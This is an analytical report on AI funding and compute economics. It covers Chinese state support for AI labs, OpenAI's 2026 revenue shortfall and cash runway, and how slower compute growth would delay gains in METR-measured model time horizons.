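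Investors had put 282 billion yuan of equity into Chinese AI by August 21. If the 25% applies to that total, the state contributed about 70 billion yuan ($10.5 billion). That equals 7.5% of this year's projected capex, but the 70 billion excludes spending by China Mobile and the two other state-owned telecom companies, whose data centres are included in the capex figure.

A broader definition gives a much higher state share. Meta-Guide's *China’s accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* reports a Bank of America projection that Chinese AI capex would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan from government. Rhodium Group's figures imply total capex of only about 460 billion yuan that year, so the two estimates must cover different spending. The state may well pay for a large part of China's AI infrastructure but little of its model development.

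City funding mattered more when private money was scarce. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai, equal to a fifth of what the four start-ups raised privately that year. Local officials commonly require a company they fund to invest in their area. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals also let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as a listing date, which makes the funding closer to a loan than to ordinary equity.

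### Vouchers, power, loans and government customers

Several Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which refund part of what a company pays to rent compute. The vouchers can help a small start-up a great deal, but Shanghai's entire 600 million yuan in voucher funding would buy only about 32 of the Nvidia servers that DeepSeek wants.

Electricity subsidies are also small compared with the cost of a data centre. Some provinces have cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. A one-gigawatt site running all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay about $530 million for electricity. Halving the price would save about $260 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of building and equipping such a site at American prices. Part of that saving only offsets the cost of the extra power that less efficient Chinese chips use.

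State-directed lending is larger but hard to connect to frontier models. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that small and medium-sized technology companies had 3.27 trillion yuan of outstanding loans at the end of 2024, up 21% from a year earlier. Most of these companies are not involved in training large models. As with the American loan for Three Mile Island, the subsidy is only the interest saved, so a lab that borrowed 10 billion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate would gain 100 million yuan a year.

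Government customers used to matter most to Z.ai. In 2025, the company earned 73.7% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own systems, often for government bodies, state companies and banks, at a gross margin of about 49%. One customer was Hangzhou's city investment group, whose industrial fund had also invested in Z.ai. Installations fell to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Z.ai chose to shrink this business because each installation needed its own delivery and maintenance, which kept costs from falling as sales grew.

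### Why are the models only months behind?

State support could explain the small gap if public money had paid for the compute, researchers and suppliers that the labs needed. Wang makes the best case for this view, arguing that private investors follow the government's signals about which industries to back, so a modest public investment can draw in much more private money. Competition between subsidized companies has also cut the price of model access by more than 90%, which spreads the technology but hurts the companies' profits.

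The same system has wasted a lot of money. Investors and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where power is cheapest. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

The other explanation is that following costs less than leading, because a lab can copy what has worked elsewhere. It can read published research, build on models others have released, and train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). If a leader spent $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final training run, a follower that could skip two-thirds of the experiments would spend $400 million to reach the same result a few months later.

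Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The Chinese labs are only months behind despite this difference, which suggests that followers save a great deal. How much of the saving comes from distillation is disputed. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States, argues that American labs overstate its importance and that their own figures show little access by Chinese developers. Skilled researchers may also help explain why the gap is small. Yap notes that more than half of the studies at the top AI conference had lead authors based in China.

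The timing favours the explanation that catching up is cheaper, since public money seems to have followed DeepSeek's success more than it caused it. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it internationally known, in January 2025. The government set up the national AI fund that same month, and the fund bought its stake in DeepSeek a year and a half later. State investors have since supplied about 29.5 billion yuan to DeepSeek, roughly a tenth of what the four start-ups have raised in 2026. The state's true share of that total is probably higher, because state investors may also have invested in the other three.

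The evidence is weaker for chips, where the state has invested heavily for more than a decade and private investors might not have done so alone. But Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives, so state support for chips may matter more for future models than it has for today's. And if Chinese labs spend less because they follow the frontier, China's record gives little idea of how much a state would have to spend to lead.

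### What export controls do to the comparison

American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending doesn't always mean a shortage of money. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Supplies improved as domestic production rose and Nvidia's H200 chips began to arrive in August 2026. In November, however, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres.

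The controls also raise chip prices in China. During the four months of DeepSeek's second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with more than 220,000 at a fifth of the price. The markup would cost it about 84 billion yuan, three times what state investors put into the round. DeepSeek will also spend on staff, rented computing and cheaper chips, so it will pay less in markup than this.

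Without the controls, Chinese labs could train larger models with the money they already have, and the government would have less reason to invest so much in domestic chips. But the labs might still be unable to match American spending. Liang says DeepSeek "simply can't afford to train the largest models," and Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report, told The New York Times that finance will probably limit China more than chips will in the long run. By November 20, Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen 43% since late July, which will make it harder for the labs to keep raising money by selling shares.

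## How would disappointing revenue reach training budgets?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months before, so the early effects of a shortfall are already visible. Forlini puts that about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of $62.5 billion and a gap of $12.5 billion a year. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, cites the same Wall Street Journal report but writes that OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more than it got, which would make the gap just under $10 billion. The calculations below use the larger gap.

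### OpenAI's shortfall

The miss barely affects 2026. OpenAI now expects $35 billion in revenue for the year, which 杨 reports is about 16% above an earlier forecast. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) reports that the figure in the July investor presentation was $36 billion.

OpenAI is more likely to miss its forecast for 2027. If it starts that year with annualized revenue of $50 billion, it would have to grow about 11% a month to take in the forecast $105 billion, and would finish the year with annualized revenue of about $175 billion. Starting from $62.5 billion, it would have needed just under 8% a month. OpenAI grew about 20% in July, so 11% is possible, but it has hardly grown since September.

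The Journal's sources blamed the stall at least partly on the reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding but praised OpenAI's computer-use feature. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending, and Deutscher reports slower demand from businesses and consumers. Forlini also mentions Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but these came out in late November and December, too late to explain much of the stall, which began in October. OpenAI replied that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, but that was before the stall.

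On December 4, the day after the Journal published its report, the S&P 500 fell about 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, lost 12%, and Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years.

OpenAI was only part of the reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before. Nvidia was also likely to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly looking into its accounting. AI shares had been falling before any of this, as Troise reported on November 25 in *AI rout drags Wall Street lower, S&P 500 slumps 2.7%*.

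An earlier fall in AI stocks, on October 8, is a better guide to the effect of news about OpenAI alone. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, linked it to news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not $70 billion. The October share prices below come from a Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (2026).

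| Company | Fall on October 8 | Fall on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.9% | almost 8% |
| AMD | 3.9% | 8% |
| Broadcom | 4.4% | almost 8% |
| Intel | 5.3% | 7% |

If bad news about OpenAI alone caused the October falls, such news could account for a little over a third of Nvidia's December loss and about half of Broadcom's. The comparison is loose because some of the shares had risen for several days before October 8, so investors may have been taking profits. Even so, Nvidia and Broadcom together lost about $240 billion in market value that day, 12 times the revision to OpenAI's revenue.

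Anthropic's shares were roughly flat on the afternoon of December 4 and ended the day 4% higher. Investors seem to have expected OpenAI's suppliers to suffer, but not its main rival.

### How long would the cash last?

When a lab loses revenue, it also saves some of the cost of serving customers. The effect on its cash depends on the margin, which here means the part of each lost dollar that it can't recover by spending less:

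years of cash = cash ÷ (yearly burn + lost revenue × margin)

The table assumes that OpenAI has $130 billion, would burn $45 billion a year without a shortfall, and raises no more money. The consumer case assumes annualized consumer revenue of $20 billion, in line with the rough estimate for September.

| Case | Revenue lost per year | Years of cash, 50% margin | Years of cash, 100% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
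| No shortfall | – | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total revenue stays $12.5bn below plan | $12.5bn | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Consumer revenue halves | $10bn | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Both | $22.5bn | 2.3 | 1.9 |

In the short run the 100% column is more realistic, because OpenAI has to pay for contracted chips whether or not customers use them. If it has only $100 billion, as the lower September reports suggest, every figure in the table falls by almost a quarter. But the $45 billion forecast may already reflect part of the shortfall, in which case the table overstates the damage.

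OpenAI expects its cash burn to vary from year to year. Under its plan, it would have about $85 billion left at the end of 2027 and then burn an average of $64 billion a year, so its money would run out in spring 2029. Losing $12.5 billion in revenue a year, with no drop in costs, would bring that forward to late 2028. Neither date is close enough to force a cut in training spending now.

A growing gap is much more dangerous. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027, it would take in $55 billion less than it forecasts for the year. It would finish 2027 with about $58 billion left if the missing revenue had a 50% margin, or $30 billion if the margin were 100%. Since it plans to burn an average of $64 billion a year after that, it would have to raise money or cut spending well before the end of 2028.

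These losses are small compared with spending by the largest technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect about $730 billion of capex in 2026. At that rate, they spend $10 billion, half of OpenAI's annual consumer revenue, in about five days. They could easily afford to replace the lost revenue, but they would need a reason to. If they took the loss as a sign that demand for AI was weaker than they thought, they might cut their own planned spending by much more than $10 billion.

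### From a lower valuation to fewer chips

A lab's valuation usually changes first, because investors can change their minds in a day. OpenAI's current round values it at 25 times its annualized revenue. At the same multiple, revenue of $62.5 billion would have supported a valuation of about $1.56 trillion, roughly $310 billion more than the $1.25 trillion it is asking for. The multiple also tends to fall when growth slows, so the loss could be larger.

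A lower valuation costs a lab cash only when it sells shares. Anthropic sold about 5.4% of itself in its IPO. If OpenAI sold the same percentage, it would raise $76 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it wanted in September, or $54 billion at $1 trillion. Dina reports that two investors think OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly. Anthropic also raised less than it might have. According to Faisal, investors had first expected it to list at $2 trillion, and the same shares would have raised $27 billion more at that price.

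Debt is another channel. In October, 第一财经 described reports that Broadcom was in early talks about $50 billion of debt to pay for OpenAI's custom chips. Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $500 million a year. Interest rates may also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, since investors widely expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter point in mid-December.

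Suppliers' willingness to guarantee loans matters more than the interest rate. 第一财经 also mentions reports that Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion for OpenAI's data-centre projects. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would support about 6.6 gigawatts. Losing $12.5 billion of revenue would directly remove the funding for about a third of a gigawatt, but if weak sales also led Nvidia to shrink or withdraw the guarantee, OpenAI could lose many times that capacity. Nvidia's own troubles could also lead it to cut the guarantee, even if OpenAI's sales recovered.

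OpenAI's finances also depend on AMD's share price, because as OpenAI buys AMD's chips, it earns the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Bad news about OpenAI can lower AMD's share price, which reduces the value of that right.

If raising money became more expensive, a lab would probably sign fewer new contracts before it gave up any existing ones. Suppose a lab has four gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and has signed contracts that will bring it to seven in 2027 and ten in 2028. It had planned to contract for another five gigawatts for 2029, but after a bad year it contracts for only three. Its capacity in 2027 and 2028 doesn't change. In 2029 it has 13 gigawatts, which is 13% less than planned but still 30% more than in 2028.

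The delay comes partly from construction and partly from the contracts. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and some leases Oracle has signed start as late as its 2029 fiscal year. A lab with a firm contract saves nothing by leaving the chips unused. It can save money only if the supplier releases it, finds another tenant or agrees to deliver later.

OpenAI may be able to negotiate such delays, because its suppliers might prefer late payment to a default. 鲍 reports that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business all depend on contracts with OpenAI for a considerable part of their future revenue. But contracts protect OpenAI less if the supplier runs short of money. Oracle has a credit rating one notch above junk and a falling share price, and it still has to finance buildings before OpenAI pays rent on them. OpenAI could therefore get its chips late even if it kept all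 its promises.

About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went on short-term contracts, so it could cut that spending within months. Its firm contracts are mostly for future capacity and will make up more of its compute bill as the equipment arrives.

### Moving chips between research and customers

A lab can also change how it uses the chips it already has, and a shortfall can push this in either direction.

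If customers want less than a lab planned for, some inference capacity stands idle. If OpenAI splits its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 evenly between inference and research, inference demand 20% below plan would free $5 billion of compute. Moving it to research would increase research compute by a fifth, and $5 billion is about twice the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs this year. Disappointing sales could therefore speed up research for a while, as long as the lab can still pay its bills.

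A lab that is short of cash has the opposite incentive, to move compute from research to serving customers. If each dollar of compute used for customers brings in two dollars of revenue, moving $5 billion would bring in $10 billion. That would close most of OpenAI's gap and shrink research compute by a fifth. This works only if customers are waiting for capacity. If revenue has fallen because customers don't want the product, the lab would have to cut its price to sell the extra capacity, or would not sell it at all.

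Hardware limits these moves. The chips that Broadcom is developing with OpenAI are for inference, so they may be a poor substitute for Nvidia's chips in a large training run. They could still help with reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of attempts at each task.

OpenAI has $130 billion in hand, so it is under little pressure to take chips away from research. It is less clear whether it has any spare inference capacity. Use can grow while revenue stays flat, because OpenAI has been cutting its prices. If the average price fell 20% while customers used 25% more, revenue would stay the same, but OpenAI would need more chips to serve them unless its models became more efficient.

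### Why the cause of a shortfall matters

The same missing $12.5 billion can have very different effects on training, depending on why it is missing.

A lab whose models disappoint customers has a strong reason to spend more on research, since a better model is the obvious way to win them back. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which suggests that sales can recover within a few quarters. If OpenAI's revenue falls short mainly because of GPT-6.2, total spending on frontier training should change little, because customers who prefer Claude will pay Anthropic. A shortfall would be far more serious if models from every lab stopped improving in ways that customers would pay for. No rival would then collect the lost revenue, and investors would have to lower their forecasts for the whole industry.

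Price competition does lasting damage more easily. 鲍 reports that OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and to compete with cheap open-weight models. Whether a lower price hurts depends on whether the lab's costs fall too. If a lab sells a million tasks at $10 each, and each costs $4 to run, it has $6 million left for research and everything else.

| | Price per task | Cost per task | Left over from 1 million tasks | Tasks needed to earn $6m again |
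|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $4 | $6m | 1 million |
| Price and cost both halve | $5 | $2 | $3m | 2 million |
| Only the price halves | $5 | $4 | $1m | 6 million |

If better software or hardware brings the price down, the lab needs twice as many sales but the same inference budget. If rivals force the price down, it needs six times as many sales and six times the inference budget. Most real price cuts probably combine both causes.

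Price competition can also take money out of frontier training. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Google still pays for a frontier lab's research, but one who moves to an open-weight model may pay a hosting company that doesn't train models. Most of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash went to such companies. Lower prices may still increase total spending if customers find enough new uses, but the labs that paid for the research may receive only a small part of that spending.

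A credit shock works in the other direction, from the capital markets to the lab. Customer demand may hold up while lenders want higher rates and investors want lower valuations. The November fall in AI shares came before the report about OpenAI's sales, and Landymore attributes the wider downturn to worries about the industry's spending and a possible regulatory crackdown after the midterm elections. A lab with plenty of revenue can slow its expansion and wait, but one that depends on new funding has to cut spending, as do suppliers that borrow to build for it. This kind of shortfall is the hardest for a rival to fill because many companies would be looking for money at the same time.

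Legal and safety limits can stop training even when there is enough money. After a series of safety incidents this autumn, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference that involved tool use by its frontier models. It also ruled out a 2026 stock market listing and reportedly dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI still has to pay for its chips during a pause. Its research compute costs roughly $480 million a week, so two weeks without any research would waste about $1 billion unless it could use the chips for other work.

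Limits like these also affect later revenue. If OpenAI did abandon GPT-6.1, it began the fourth quarter without a model that its sales plan may have counted on. A safety problem could then have caused part of the revenue shortfall that its critics blame on weak models. More money would not solve the safety problem, and a lab that trained faster to make up lost time might cause another incident.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

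OpenAI is the most exposed of the three because it already spends more than twice what it earns and depends the most on consumer subscriptions. It has time to adjust, but any lasting shortfall adds to the amount it must raise from investors who are now reluctant.

Anthropic could absorb a similar loss for longer. If its third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and its costs had stayed the same, its positive cash flow of $2.6 billion would have become a burn of about $0.8 billion, which its cash could cover for decades. The danger for Anthropic is that its revenue stops growing while its compute bills keep rising under contracts it has already signed. If its annual compute bill doubled from $40 billion to $80 billion and revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would burn about $30 billion a year. The $212 billion or less that it held after the IPO would then last about seven years, and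 further growth in the bill would quickly shorten that.

Google DeepMind is the least exposed to weak sales of its own models. A loss of $10 billion a year would be about 2% of Alphabet's revenue and 5% of its 2026 capex. Alphabet could even gain if OpenAI's customers moved to Gemini, and Forlini cites OpenRouter data that show Neon gaining market share. But Alphabet's capex now exceeds its cash flow, so a credit shock or a fall in advertising would affect it more than lost subscriptions. Alphabet is also such a large supplier to Anthropic and shareholder in it that trouble at Anthropic could cost Alphabet more than a bad year for Gemini.

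## How far would slower spending delay AI progress?

A lab that cuts its spending gets fewer chips than it planned. How much that delays progress depends on how closely the ability of its models follows compute. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times paid professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

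A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models usually finish faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the people METR pays are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would need less time. A model's chance of success at its horizon is about even on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

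### Why horizons should follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. They start from the idea that a model's horizon depends on two things multiplied together, its training compute and the efficiency of the lab's methods. If a new method gives the same result with a third of the chips, efficiency has tripled. In the version that fits their data, the horizon rises as a power of that product:

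horizon = constant × (efficiency × training compute)^γ

The estimated value of γ is about 0.45, so a lab that quadrupled its training compute without changing its methods would get a horizon about 1.9 times as long.

Better methods come from experiments, which also need chips. More experimental compute speeds up discovery, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

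Dividing both sides by efficiency gives efficiency's growth rate, which is proportional to (experimental compute)^λ ÷ efficiency^β. This rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency growth settles at that rate within months when compute is growing quickly.

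If a lab divides its research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into one:

growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, in doublings. If compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice. This halves the growth rate of compute, and with it the growth rate of the horizon.

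In earlier work with Epoch AI's Anson Ho, Whitfill estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.9. Historical growth rates give a similar figure. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3x a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

### The test and the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes built with the same methods, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because two things can grow steadily together without one causing the other. If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

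A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the smaller models had far more training text relative to their size than the largest one. Adjusting for this raised the fit to 94.9%. This supports the rule reasonably well, but the data come from only two model families. Most of the horizons were also inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

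Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of the 2029 date implied by the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years.

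The delays could be longer, because a curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. With that curve, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

Accounting for human researchers changes the estimated slowdown only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues let efficiency depend on staff as well as experiments, and assumed OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

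The dates are already outdated because horizons have grown much faster than the old trend and OpenAI has raised its spending plans. The rule can still be applied to today's figures.

### A slowdown from today's trend

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching a horizon of one month of full-time work (about 167 hours) would take 2.6 more doublings, and reaching one year (about 2,000 hours) would take 6.2. If the trend continued, models would reach these horizons in about September 2027 and October 2028.

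If growth slowed today, the delay would be:

delay = doublings needed × current doubling time × (old compute growth ÷ new compute growth − 1)

If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, the part in brackets would equal 1, and horizons would double every 7.2 months. Models would reach horizons of 167 hours in about June 2028 and 2,000 hours in August 2030. The bottom row of the table shows the case where labs spend the same amount every year and gain compute only from better chips, which Epoch AI estimates have become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

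| Compute growth after the slowdown | Horizon doubling time | Delay to 167 hours | Delay to 2,000 hours | Delay to 2,000 hours if the slowdown starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 4.5 months | 2.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2x a year | 7.2 months | 9.5 months | 22 months | 10 months |
| 1.3x a year (flat spending) | 19 months | 3.4 years | 8 years | 3.7 years |

The last column is more realistic for a revenue shortfall, because labs contract for compute a year or more ahead. If the slowdown began a year from now, models would already have passed 167 hours, so it would not delay that milestone.

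A one-time loss of money would delay AI progress much less than slower spending growth would. OpenAI's forecasts for 2027 imply spending of about $145 billion, including about $90 billion on compute if compute's share stayed the same as in 2026. If a $12.5 billion revenue shortfall came entirely out of compute, OpenAI would have 14% less of it. Its compute would have to grow 16% to make up the difference, which would take about six weeks at 4x growth a year or two and a half months at 2x. Progress would fall years behind only if spending growth stayed low for years at every leading lab.

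### Why horizons have sped up

The rule explains the current trend poorly. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is about 10x growth a year. If they grew only as fast as compute, as they did until 2025, compute would also be growing about 10x a year, but OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4x.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic sped up about twofold while growth in its training compute did not. Unless the measurements are wrong, something other than compute growth must account for much of the acceleration. Anthropic's compute bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, an annual rate of more than 8x, but part of that increase came from higher prices and part went on serving customers.

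Changes to METR's tasks could make AI progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. In November it added longer tasks, which were badly needed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out early in the year, its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

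Comparing horizons across these versions gives a doubling time longer than 3.6 months. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and growth from there to 27 hours in a year means a doubling every 4.9 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours means a doubling every 4.2 months. These checks are rough because a model might score differently on the old and new tasks, but they suggest that the true doubling time may be longer than 3.6 months. If it were 4.9 months, every delay in the table that starts now would be about a third longer.

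In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR's most skilled professionals did the hardest tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the others, which could distort the trend.

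Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons had reached about an hour by March 2025, so the recent doublings have come in the harder range, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

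Training methods better explain the acceleration, at least its early part. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days. The acceleration therefore began before AI agents could do much research, at about the time labs started using reinforcement learning heavily to train models to reason. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because software can check the answers. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

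The acceleration may not last if reinforcement learning caused it. A lab that raises this kind of training from 1% to 30% of its research compute gets a one-time 30-fold increase, on top of any growth in its total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, which also estimated growth at 10x a year, expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Progress would then depend more on total compute, so a spending cut would slow it more than it would today.

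The remaining explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

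In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers an alternative to METR's account. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, so Anthropic's may come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, made later. The public data fit both accounts about equally well.

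The break is even sharper in OpenAI's pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw attributes the faster fall mostly to a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with chips to spare. Broader capability indices show no such break. METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If gw is right, a lab can keep improving its models for a while after its spending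 slows, by using research and chips it already has.

These explanations matter for the delay because some of today's growth in horizons may not depend on compute growth. Horizons double 3.3 times a year, and under the old relationship, 4x compute growth would account for about two of those doublings. If the other 1.3 continued regardless, slowing compute growth to 2x would delay 2,000-hour tasks by about 10 months instead of 22, and flat spending would delay them by 21 months instead of eight years. These lower figures are probably more accurate for the next year or two, but the delays would be longer if the gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

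### How long can compute keep growing this fast?

Compute growth may slow even if revenue does not disappoint, and a shortfall would then be responsible for only part of the delay.

One reason is that bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. A lab can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy $1 billion of them in about half a year. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and $300 billion of compute would require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

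Investors prefer to expand in stages and see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Longer lead times delay that evidence. Epoch AI calculated that a lab on OpenAI's 2025 trend would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but that lead times would push this back to about 2035. Weak sales would add to the delay, because investors would see them when deciding whether to fund the next stage.

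The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2x a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and it roughly tripled in 2026. Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Epoch AI still expected lead times to slow growth, but said the effect could be half as large.

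The second limit is the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the AI industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic at least one million, together 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If they started with 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five.

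Long before that, they would have to compete with each other, Google and Meta for whatever was left, and their growth would fall towards the industry's overall rate. Keeping growth at 4x would require the world to more than double its AI capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If growth fell to 3x, the delays would be a matter of months, as shown in the top row of the table.

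Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, expects a much sharper slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that training compute has grown so fast this decade mainly because labs spent more each year, and that funding cannot keep rising at that pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Growth would then come mostly from better chips, so repeating this decade's increase in compute would take until about 2050. Labs would also run short of natural text to train on around the same time as funding growth slows.

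Nesov argues that only a huge commercial success could keep spending growing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen to $17 billion, which makes that success more plausible than it was in 2025, but OpenAI's stall shows that it is not assured. At today's pace, models would reach 2,000-hour tasks before 2029, so a slowdown then would affect only later progress.

Neither Epoch AI nor Nesov predicts that progress would stop. If spending stayed flat, labs would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train better models on the compute they had.

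### Could AI continue the research on fixed compute?

The strongest objection to predictions of long delays is that AI could make up for the missing chips by improving research. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in the main version of their model by assuming that only experimental compute limits new methods, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing.

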